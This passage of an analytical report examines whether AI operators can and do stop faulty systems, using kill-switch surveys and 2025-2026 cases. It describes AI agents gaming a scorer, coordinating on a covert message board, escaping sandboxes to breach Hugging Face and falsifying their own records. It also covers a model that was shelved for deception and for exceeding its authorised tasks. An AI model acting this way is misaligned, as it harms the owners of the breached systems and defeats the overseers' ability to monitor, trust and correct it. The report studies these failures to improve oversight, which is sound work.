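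A company can lose track of copies even if nobody publishes them. In Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026), a survey by a seller of data-security software, 65 per cent of organisations said they had found employees using unapproved AI tools with company data in the previous 12 months. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI is now on phones, laptops and networks, and that "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". An agent that an employee set up and forgot can go undetected even if it has no ability to hide.

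Copies a system makes of itself would be even harder to remove. Sourbut suggests licensing and monitoring computing power, since a copy needs a machine to run on, but thinks this would probably be too late once a system was already replicating. Both accounts apply here, because the tendency to replicate is part of the system and the machines it can access belong to other people.

### How common the mechanisms are

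Staufer and colleagues, Kiteworks, and ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security professionals, have published figures on stop mechanisms and records.

| Source | Sample | Stopping | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staufer and colleagues, mostly university researchers | 30 agents, as of the end of 2025 | 20 document a way to pause or stop; 4 document none although they run autonomously | 12 offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice at the usage limit |
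| ISACA, which sells AI training and credentials | More than 3,400 professionals in audit, security, privacy and related fields | 56% do not know how quickly they could halt an AI system; 32% say within an hour; 7% say longer | 43% are highly confident that they could investigate and explain a serious incident |
| Kiteworks, which sells data-security software | 459 professionals, nearly all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees | 21% or 30% have a kill switch, as the report gives both figures | 50% cannot produce a complete record of AI data access within one business day |

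The index is the most careful of the three, but Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and correspondence with developers, and did not test whether any stop option worked. A product might have a stop option that isn't documented, or a documented one that fails. The four agents without a documented stop option were Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n.

ISACA's 56 per cent measures what respondents know, which may differ from what their organisations can do. A privacy officer may not know how quickly the engineers could halt an agent. That ignorance is still a weakness if the person who has to order a shutdown shares it. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* reports that 39 per cent of respondents to the same poll did not know whether their organisation had a documented shutdown process. ISACA reports that only 12 per cent said their organisation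 had one and tested it regularly.

Kiteworks' figures need more caution, because companies that sell safeguards benefit when customers think safeguards are scarce, and because the report gives two different rates for the same mechanism. The percentages also seem to cover every organisation surveyed, although only 64 per cent had deployed AI, and an organisation with no AI doesn't need a switch. If every organisation with a switch had deployed AI, the rate among deployers would be 33 per cent using the lower figure and 47 per cent using the higher.

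Kiteworks also claims that the gap widened, because 60 per cent of organisations lacked a kill switch in its previous survey and 79 per cent in this one, but the difference may simply reflect who answered. The earlier survey had 225 respondents and this one had 459, and nothing indicates that they were the same people. The earlier survey, *Data Security and Compliance Risk*, contains a more useful comparison within a single sample. In it, 58 per cent of organisations monitored their AI systems and 40 per cent had a kill switch, so some could apparently watch an agent misbehave but had no dedicated means of stopping it.

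Anthropic's data look more reassuring. About 80 per cent of the tool calls it examined came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and 73 per cent appeared to involve a person in some way. But Anthropic sells the model behind these agents, so it benefits if they look safe. Its figures also don't measure whether an agent can be stopped, since one with restricted permissions may still have no stop button.

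Even taken cautiously, the surveys support the operator account in one respect, because many organisations have not prepared to stop even an agent that would not resist. But the word "operator" can hide a division of responsibility between a platform and its customer. If a business platform can only stop all of a customer's agents together, the customer can't add a way to stop them individually, although it can revoke one agent's credentials or choose another product. Staufer and colleagues describe such an agent as a joint product of the platform and the business that deploys it, neither of which can fully see what the other has contributed.

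None of the surveys measured how often harm continued because a stop mechanism or log was missing. But Kiteworks found that 22 per cent of organisations with AI deployed had revised, rolled back or restricted at least one deployment in the previous 12 months because of data security concerns. Many operators can evidently make such corrections, at least when they have time to plan them.

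## Operators who can stop a system but keep it running

An operator may have complete logs and a working stop mechanism but still leave a faulty system running because stopping it would cost too much. Better engineering does not solve this problem, because the obstacle is the operator's interest in keeping the system running.

### The incentive argument

An operator that stops a profitable system loses revenue immediately. Some customers will move to a rival and may not come back. Others will object because they have built their own work around the system, which Sourbut calls dependence. The harm from continuing is uncertain when the operator has to decide, and much of it falls on other people. An operator that counts only its own gains and losses will therefore stop later than one that had to bear all the harm.

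Suppose a company's agent earns £20,000 a day and may have a fault that does £100,000 of harm a day. If the company bears a quarter of the harm, a real fault costs it £25,000 a day, so it stops the agent only when it thinks the fault is at least 80 per cent likely. If it bore all the harm, it would stop the agent at 20 per cent. If new complaints raise the probability by 10 points a day, the company stops the agent six days later than it would if it bore all the harm.

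A small change can make the company refuse to stop the agent, not just delay. If stopping also sends £10,000 a day of other business to a rival, the company loses £30,000 a day by stopping and saves at most £25,000, so it will carry on even when it is certain of the fault. If instead there is no rival and an older version of the agent would still bring in £18,000 a day, stopping costs only £2,000 a day, and the company should switch to the older version as soon as it thinks the fault is 8 per cent likely.

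In the strong version of the argument, operators will not stop a profitable system. In the weak version, they stop it late, or stop only systems that earn little. The same calculation can lead to either result depending on the figures, and a law that only required operators to have a stop mechanism would not change those figures.

The argument also leaves out that customers may get much more from an agent than they pay for it. A company that ignores this extra benefit may stop a useful system too early. Operators stop too late only if the harm they ignore is greater than the benefit they ignore.

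### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A provider may be slow to stop a system because its shutdown process is slow, not because it is reluctant, so it helps to know how fast a provider can withdraw a model when it has to. Anthropic had to do this in June 2026. On 9 June it had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

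At 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, in or outside the US, including its own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it removed both models for everyone. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) had reported the shutdown by 12.25 a.m., about seven hours after the order arrived.

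The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed that this justified recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new frontier model releases. It later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 had found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit.

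On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available again from 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests, which it said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Blocked requests go to the less capable Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints from users who found the restored model worse. Anthropic also promised to expand the government's early access to its most capable models for testing. Bove (2026) described the settlement as a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

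A provider can therefore withdraw a hosted model from all its customers within hours. Anthropic did so to comply with a legal order that it publicly disagreed with, and it had a lot to lose. Kahn reports that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing that month, that a recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion, and that the order might put investors off. Disobeying the government would presumably have done the company even more harm, so its compliance doesn't show whether it would have withdrawn the model without the order.

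Anthropic's objection does not prove that incentives had distorted its judgement, either. If weaker models could do the same things, removing Fable prevented very little harm, and a company that bore all of that harm might have left the model running too. But Anthropic had the most to lose from a suspension, and it ran the comparison with weaker models itself. By Anthropic's account, outside researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Some observers also doubted the government's motives, because Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's contract terms earlier in the year.

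Two circumstances reduced Anthropic's loss. Its other models stayed available, so customers could switch to them. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic's main rival was therefore not entirely free to take advantage.

For the most severe future jailbreaks, techniques that get round a model's safeguards, Anthropic has committed to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms the severity. Its plans for future jailbreaks do not include a promise to withdraw the model. It supports a government power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law, and it wants the rules to apply equally to all frontier developers. Equal rules would weaken one of the main reasons to keep a model running, because a company that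 stopped would no longer lose customers to a rival that kept going.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI was under no such order in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for most ChatGPT users. The update had made the model more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

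OpenAI's withdrawal is the clearest counterexample to the strong version, because it pulled the main model of a very popular product within days and nobody forced it to. But the withdrawal probably cost it very little. ChatGPT kept running on the earlier version, so OpenAI was like the company with a replacement that brings in nearly as much.

Incentives seem to have mattered more before the launch. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released it based on those results and later admitted this was the wrong decision.

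The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees about the period. Slashdot's summary of the findings, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, says that OpenAI overruled the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. In both accounts, data about users outweighed staff concerns, but the accounts differ on whether the data measured how much people liked the model or how often they returned to it. Return visits are more closely tied to revenue.

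The rollback also removed only the latest change. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received puzzling emails as early as March from people who were having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says that the Times identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to the chatbot, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. These figures cover ChatGPT in general, not one update, and do not establish how many of the crises the chatbot caused.

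OpenAI has since made ChatGPT safer, which meant "less usage", according to a line from Hill's article that varunprajan quotes in *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*. So the company did accept a commercial loss, some time after the first warnings. That fits the weak version, although OpenAI may have needed part of that time to work out what the emails meant.

### GPT-4o's withdrawal, return and retirement

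OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, records that the older models disappeared as soon as an account received GPT-5, with no transition period. OpenAI did this partly to spare people from choosing between models, not to correct a fault.

Many users protested the removal of GPT-4o, which some relied on for creative work and others for emotional support. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user credited the model with helping them through anxiety and depression. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some subscribers cancelled. On 8 August Altman announced that OpenAI would bring the model back for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users had it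 again. *GPT-4o is back in ChatGPT* reports that he called the abrupt removal "a mistake".

This case supports the premise about dependent customers better than any other. OpenAI gave way after one day and restored GPT-4o to paying customers, although it had acknowledged the week before that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

The users' objections had some merit, though. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, called the issue ethically complicated, because ChatGPT should be more careful with vulnerable people, but someone who relies on a model for advice may suffer if it disappears without warning. When people are attached to a system, their objections are both a commercial problem for the operator and evidence that stopping it would hurt someone. An outsider can't easily tell whether the operator is responding to the commercial problem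 or to the potential harm.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that most people had moved to GPT-5.2 and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It had also given its newer models more of the warmth that people missed. The company thus removed the model once few customers were left to object, as the weak version predicts. But companies also retire unpopular products for ordinary reasons, and OpenAI did not present this as a safety measure. As in August, GPT-4o stayed available through the API, which other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models.

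### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it removed that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

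A simple game shows why rivals make a promise to pause hard to keep. Suppose two developers each get 3 points if both pause and 1 if both carry on. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each developer scores higher by carrying on whatever its rival does, because 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both therefore carry on and get 1 point each, although both would prefer 3.

Even a developer that cared only about safety might keep running a system it could stop if it thought that pausing alone would let a less careful competitor take the lead. A developer that mainly wants revenue could use the same reasoning to justify doing the same.

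Anthropic's removal of the pledge shows that a company with a strong public commitment to safety was unwilling to keep promising that it would pause whatever its competitors did. This supports the premise about rivals, but it is only weak evidence for the strong version of the argument. Removing a pledge is different from refusing to stop, and the change does not show that Anthropic ever continued without adequate safeguards. It also concerned the development of new models, not the withdrawal of a faulty one already in use.

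### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI, by contrast, paused several kinds of work in 2026. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), it disclosed that it had suspended internal access to a model trained for long-running tasks. The model had failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI used the failures to build new tests and safeguards, then restored limited access. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI deliberately made its first controls conservative and later tuned them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

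After its research models broke into Hugging Face's systems that July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then assessed individual workloads before letting them resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. On 18 August it announced it had paused some training for two weeks, which Fortune (2026) described as the first time it had paused aspects of AI development over safety. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters it was important to start building tools to coordinate such pacing across labs and countries. In the game with two developers, this kind of coordination could let both get 3 points.

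A second training pause began in September, after OpenAI found on the 20th that a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company halted training, evaluation and other uses of its most capable models that involved tools. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its own research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet.

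The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI fixed these flaws and restarted training on 1 October, after 11 days. OpenAI did not disclose the restart until 23 October. It kept one restriction after the pause. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and gives them stored web pages to practise on. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the day before the disclosure, two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. This makes it hard to judge whether 11 days was long enough.

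### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI treats this decision as separate from the pause, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted*. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in internal tests, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

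The model had improved in other ways, and was less likely than its predecessor to give up before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is hard to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model for safety reasons.

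OpenAI gave up a planned launch the day before its annual developer conference, which was a real sacrifice. But paying customers would have noticed these faults. Businesses do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes its work, and much of the harm would have come back to OpenAI as complaints and lost sales. Under the incentive argument, delay is likely mainly where the harm falls on people who are not customers, or where customers do not recognise it as harm. Sycophancy was harder for OpenAI to catch partly because the people exposed to it seemed to enjoy it.

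OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after cancelling GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The model reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity on OpenAI's risk scale. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it is also the company's first public model at the "high" level for speeding up AI development. OpenAI responded by extending its monitoring and tightening its filters.

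The timing fits the premise about rivals but does not prove that competition set the date, since 50 days may have been enough to repair the faults. Bloomberg and InfoCity report how well the new model does on benchmarks of professional work, but not how often it exceeds its instructions or misdescribes what it has done, which would be the relevant comparison with GPT-6.1.

### What kept running

The table sets out what each decision stopped and what customers could still use.

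| Date | Who decided | What stopped | What customers could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April 2025 | OpenAI | The latest GPT-4o update | ChatGPT with the earlier GPT-4o |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI, which reversed it within days | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | GPT-5, and GPT-4o through the API |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Newer models, and GPT-4o through the API |
| 12 June 2026 | The US government restricted access; Anthropic removed it for all | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's other models |
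| August 2026 (announced) | OpenAI | Some training and research work | OpenAI's existing products |
| 20 September 2026 | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and internal tool use for its most capable models | OpenAI's existing products |
| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI launched products during the September pause. It released GPT-6 Sol and Luna in the week after the pause began, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi* reports that OpenAI upgraded Sol to GPT-6.1 at its developer conference, two days before training resumed.

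In 2026, OpenAI paused training, internal use and an unreleased model for safety reasons but kept selling its existing products. Its 30-minute rule for severe alerts also accompanies monitoring that it requires for training and evaluations, where a pause does not interrupt service to paying customers. This pattern would be expected if operators stop only what earns little.

The two training pauses could also have an innocent explanation, because the incidents behind them happened in research environments. An operator should shut down a research environment that its agents are escaping from, however much its products earn. The case of GPT-5.6 Sol comes closest to distinguishing the two explanations, because the model took part in the Hugging Face intrusion and was also sold commercially. The pause that Help Net Security describes covered research clusters, not the commercial service. But OpenAI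 had reduced the model's safeguards for the test, so its customers were using a different system, and it may have been reasonable to keep selling that one.

Pausing training may also leave expensive computers idle, and a long pause can delay the next product. These pauses count against the strong version if it means that developers will never give up an advantage for safety. If it concerns only systems that already make money, the pauses hardly test it, and the best evidence is the GPT-4o rollback, where OpenAI had a replacement ready.

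These cases show that the strong version is false as a claim about every profitable system, but it has not been tested in the conditions where it is most plausible. None of them involves a company that voluntarily withdrew a profitable system, without a replacement, because it harmed people who were not its customers.

### Famous cases and ordinary ones

All these cases come from two companies that journalists watch closely, and publicly known cases may be unusual. Suppose 100 operators discover a serious fault, and 60 stop their systems within a day while 40 keep them running. If journalists hear of one in twenty of the quick stops and half of the other cases, they will report 3 quick stops and 20 cases where the system kept running. Quick stops would then make up only 13 per cent of reported cases, against 60 per cent of all cases.

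The bias can also go the other way. If companies announce half of their 60 quick stops and outsiders discover only one in twenty of the 40 systems that kept running, the public will hear of 30 quick stops and two failures. Developers have a reason to publicise their restraint. OpenAI cited its August pause as evidence that it was "pacing model development", according to Fortune, at a time when safety experts were calling for that. A company that ignored an internal warning would have reason to keep quiet, and the public might learn of it only if employees talked to a newspaper, as they did about ChatGPT.

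OpenAI and Anthropic are also unusual operators. Both can raise very large sums from investors and have several models to offer, so withdrawing one seldom threatens the whole business. A small firm that processes its orders with a single agent may have no replacement and much less money to fall back on. But if the agent is paying the firm's money to a stranger, the firm bears most of the harm and has a strong reason to stop it quickly.

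Kiteworks' count of organisations that had corrected an AI deployment probably includes many cases that never made the news, but it doesn't show how long those organisations waited before acting. To measure the delay, researchers would need companies' internal records of when staff first suspected each fault, when they stopped the system and how much it was earning at the time.

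## Four incidents of 2026, step by step

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI published an account that gives exact times for many of the alerts, repairs and shutdowns. Three other incidents that year involved agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Much less is known about these, but their dates give some idea of how long each company took to discover what had happened and tell others.

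### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet and from other agents, and had to prove its success by retrieving secret data called a flag. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

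Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave each other messages on an internal service that supplied them with software. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents that used this improvised message board and about 700 that went on to attack Hugging Face. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions.

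Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But their reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject calculated flags. They spent the next few days looking for a way to fool the program, and turned to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how it worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the calculated flags.

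Early on 11 July, agents extracted internal passwords and keys from a Hugging Face server. They ran their first command on the company's systems at 16.07 UTC, and within 13 hours they had administrator access to several clusters of its machines. The last action Hugging Face recovered was at 14.14 on 13 July, according to its technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

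### What OpenAI noticed before the attack

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. In May, an agent with an impossible task made the first attempt to reach the internet through the software service. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and around that time an internal team saw some cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board.

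On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the software service to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. By then OpenAI had noticed the problem and knew which run to stop, so correction failed at the decision about whether to stop it.

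The incentive argument doesn't explain this decision very well. A test earns no revenue, although stopping one might delay a launch. OpenAI does not say why the staff gave that advice, but it does say that new kinds of agent behaviour do not always fit its categories for safety and security incidents, and that leaders responsible for incident response did not realise in early July how significant the message board was. It has since begun to define who can order a pause. This suggests that the main problem was unclear responsibility, which is a problem with the operator but has little to do with profit.

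### A repair that lasted two days

OpenAI acted more firmly after the agents' heavy use of the software service caused an outage late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the service. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement service, which came online early on 6 July. OpenAI also reported the flaw to the software's developer. It resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and just after midnight agents reached the public internet through the new service.

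OpenAI had carried out all five steps of correction on the flaw in the software service, but other causes remained. The tests still contained impossible tasks, and the models still looked for ways around them.

Deleting the old messages also did not undo their effect on training. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI had started training a highly persistent experimental model on 11 June, when the message board was already in use. OpenAI says that agents running the research model behind most of the attack had trained while the board and the unintended internet access existed. On 8 July, agents running that model found a new way to exchange messages. Rebuilding the service could not remove what the model had learned; that would have required returning to an earlier copy of its weights.

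### Two companies trace the same attack

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using a language model to help pick out real threats from its security data. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company then reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

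It first tried commercial AI models for the analysis, but their safeguards, which could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker, blocked the requests. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model whose released weights nobody can recall, on its own machines and finished tracing the attack in hours instead of days.

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it could not identify the model behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's monitoring tool did not raise the alert that led to the answer until 19 July, after agents had attacked OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that its agents had taken, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked two of them after the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server.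 Each company had part of the evidence, and they connected it only when they shared their findings.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had also falsified their own records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. All the alterations Wijk and colleagues noticed were small trials, and the agents' reasoning showed that these were meant to deceive the automated scorer, not human investigators. Even so, the model's behaviour made tracing harder, and better record-keeping alone might not have solved the problem.

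Many of the transcripts also ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues could not read them all themselves and used agents to read them. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught the agents making mistakes and could not rule out that the model had misled them.

### Stopping the agents and repairing the damage

Once OpenAI decided to stop the tests, it could do so fairly quickly. The alert on 19 July came at 12.03 UTC, responders began stopping the runs at 17.37, and by the next day they had blocked new ones. OpenAI's report describes no attempt by the agents to prevent the shutdown. When Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, some of the remaining agents simply noted that their credentials no longer worked. One planned to report the error on the message board and wait for the service to recover.

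At about 01.30 on 12 July many of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time, apparently without anyone intending it. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the agents' runs, but do not know what it was. The attack had therefore lost most of its momentum before either company knowingly stopped it.

On 19 July, agents running a different research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the software service, and used them to regain administrator access. Ending every earlier run would not have prevented this, because the keys and code would have remained in the service. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

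OpenAI had shut down all known work involving the research model's family by 23 July, but on 29 July it reported finding and shutting down one more version still in light use. It is now building a tool to find and halt tests across the company, which suggests it had no quick way to do so in July.

Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets. But replacing credentials could not undo the disclosure of private material. The agents had also downloaded four private code repositories and copied private data, some of which they stored in public places.

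### What the two investigations blame

CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI considers the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI attributes the security failure to unknown flaws in its software and indirect routes to the internet that its controls did not cover, and the alignment failure to its own training. For example, one agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied the answer and was rewarded, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

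OpenAI also describes the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. "Rare" is hard to accept, because the unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test, OpenAI had trained for persistence, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May. The unsolved tasks seem to have mattered a great deal, since they accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

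Wijk and colleagues pay more attention to the agents' choices. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined it. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but reasoned that it would help the group. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to copy, whereas Wijk and colleagues think they were mostly trying to understand the scorer. This matters for prevention because keeping the answers off the internet would not stop an agent looking for something else.

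The investigation covers little of what OpenAI did wrong, but this does not clear the company, because its safeguards and response were outside the agreed scope. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The investigators acknowledge that some of their drafting decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, though they stand by their conclusions.

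### Which single change would have been enough

Several changes might have prevented the attack, and the best evidence is for changes to the software and instructions around the models. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The software and system prompt that OpenAI gives its customers tell the model to stay within bounds, and using them could cut the rate to less than a hundredth of that in the research setup. If this result holds, the operator could have prevented most of the behaviour without retraining the model. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and it has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its research systems.

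Stopping the run on 27 June would probably not have been enough, because OpenAI would still have launched the July tests. Keeping all such tests closed until somebody understood the message board would have been more effective. Removing the software service would have blocked the route the agents used in July, but in May they had also reached outside sites through a second service, so they might have found another way out.

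OpenAI says its current monitoring, which examines agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That might have prevented the attack, but only if the team had acted on the alert, and staff had not acted on one in June. The later rule that makes pausing the default is meant to address this problem.

Changing the model might have worked too. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack to the research model and about 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares are weak evidence of a difference between the models, because OpenAI may have launched far more agents with one model than with the other. GPT-5.6 agents did run commands on a Hugging Face server, but they used a method that another agent had already used. Without the research model, they might never have done so. A model that reported an impossible task as impossible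 would also have had no reason to look for a way out.

The attack therefore belongs to both the system and the operator, in that changing either could have prevented it. The nine-day delay in tracing it belongs more clearly to the operator. Agents encrypted some of what they sent, but OpenAI had the transcripts of their runs all along and had no system to flag them in time.

### The Medicare portal

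On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it by August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

The first step of correction, noticing the problem, took OpenAI at least six weeks, so by then there was probably little left to stop. A list of approved websites would have kept the agent out unless it found a way round the list, and an alert on visits to government sites could have shortened the delay from weeks to hours. A more cautious model might have stayed out without either measure.

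The last step also depended on the government because only it, as the portal's owner, could check what the agent had seen or changed, close the gap and decide whether to warn anyone. The government may not have known that anything needed repair until OpenAI told it.

### The tests at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May.

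For Anthropic, the obvious single change is to configure the test correctly, which would have kept the same models away from real organisations. How much blame the models deserve depends on the information they had. If a model was told that everything within reach was part of the exercise, a human tester with the same instructions might have made the same mistake. If it had evidence that its targets were real and carried on, a better model would also have prevented the breach. The same applies to Gemini. In both cases, checking where the test's traffic was going could have revealed the problem on the first day.

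These tests and the Hugging Face attack together involve models from three developers, so neither one unusual model nor one careless company can explain them all. But each company was running its own models, so the model and the operator changed together from one case to the next, and comparing the cases cannot show which mattered more.

### Slow discovery and slow disclosure

An operator can be slow to discover an incident, slow to disclose it, or both. Slow discovery usually suggests poor monitoring or a system that conceals what it does. Slow disclosure is a decision by people who already know about the incident, who may fear for the company's reputation or need time to establish the facts. The table lists the two delays separately where the dates allow it.

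| Incident | Event | Operator knew | Disclosure | Event to discovery | Discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
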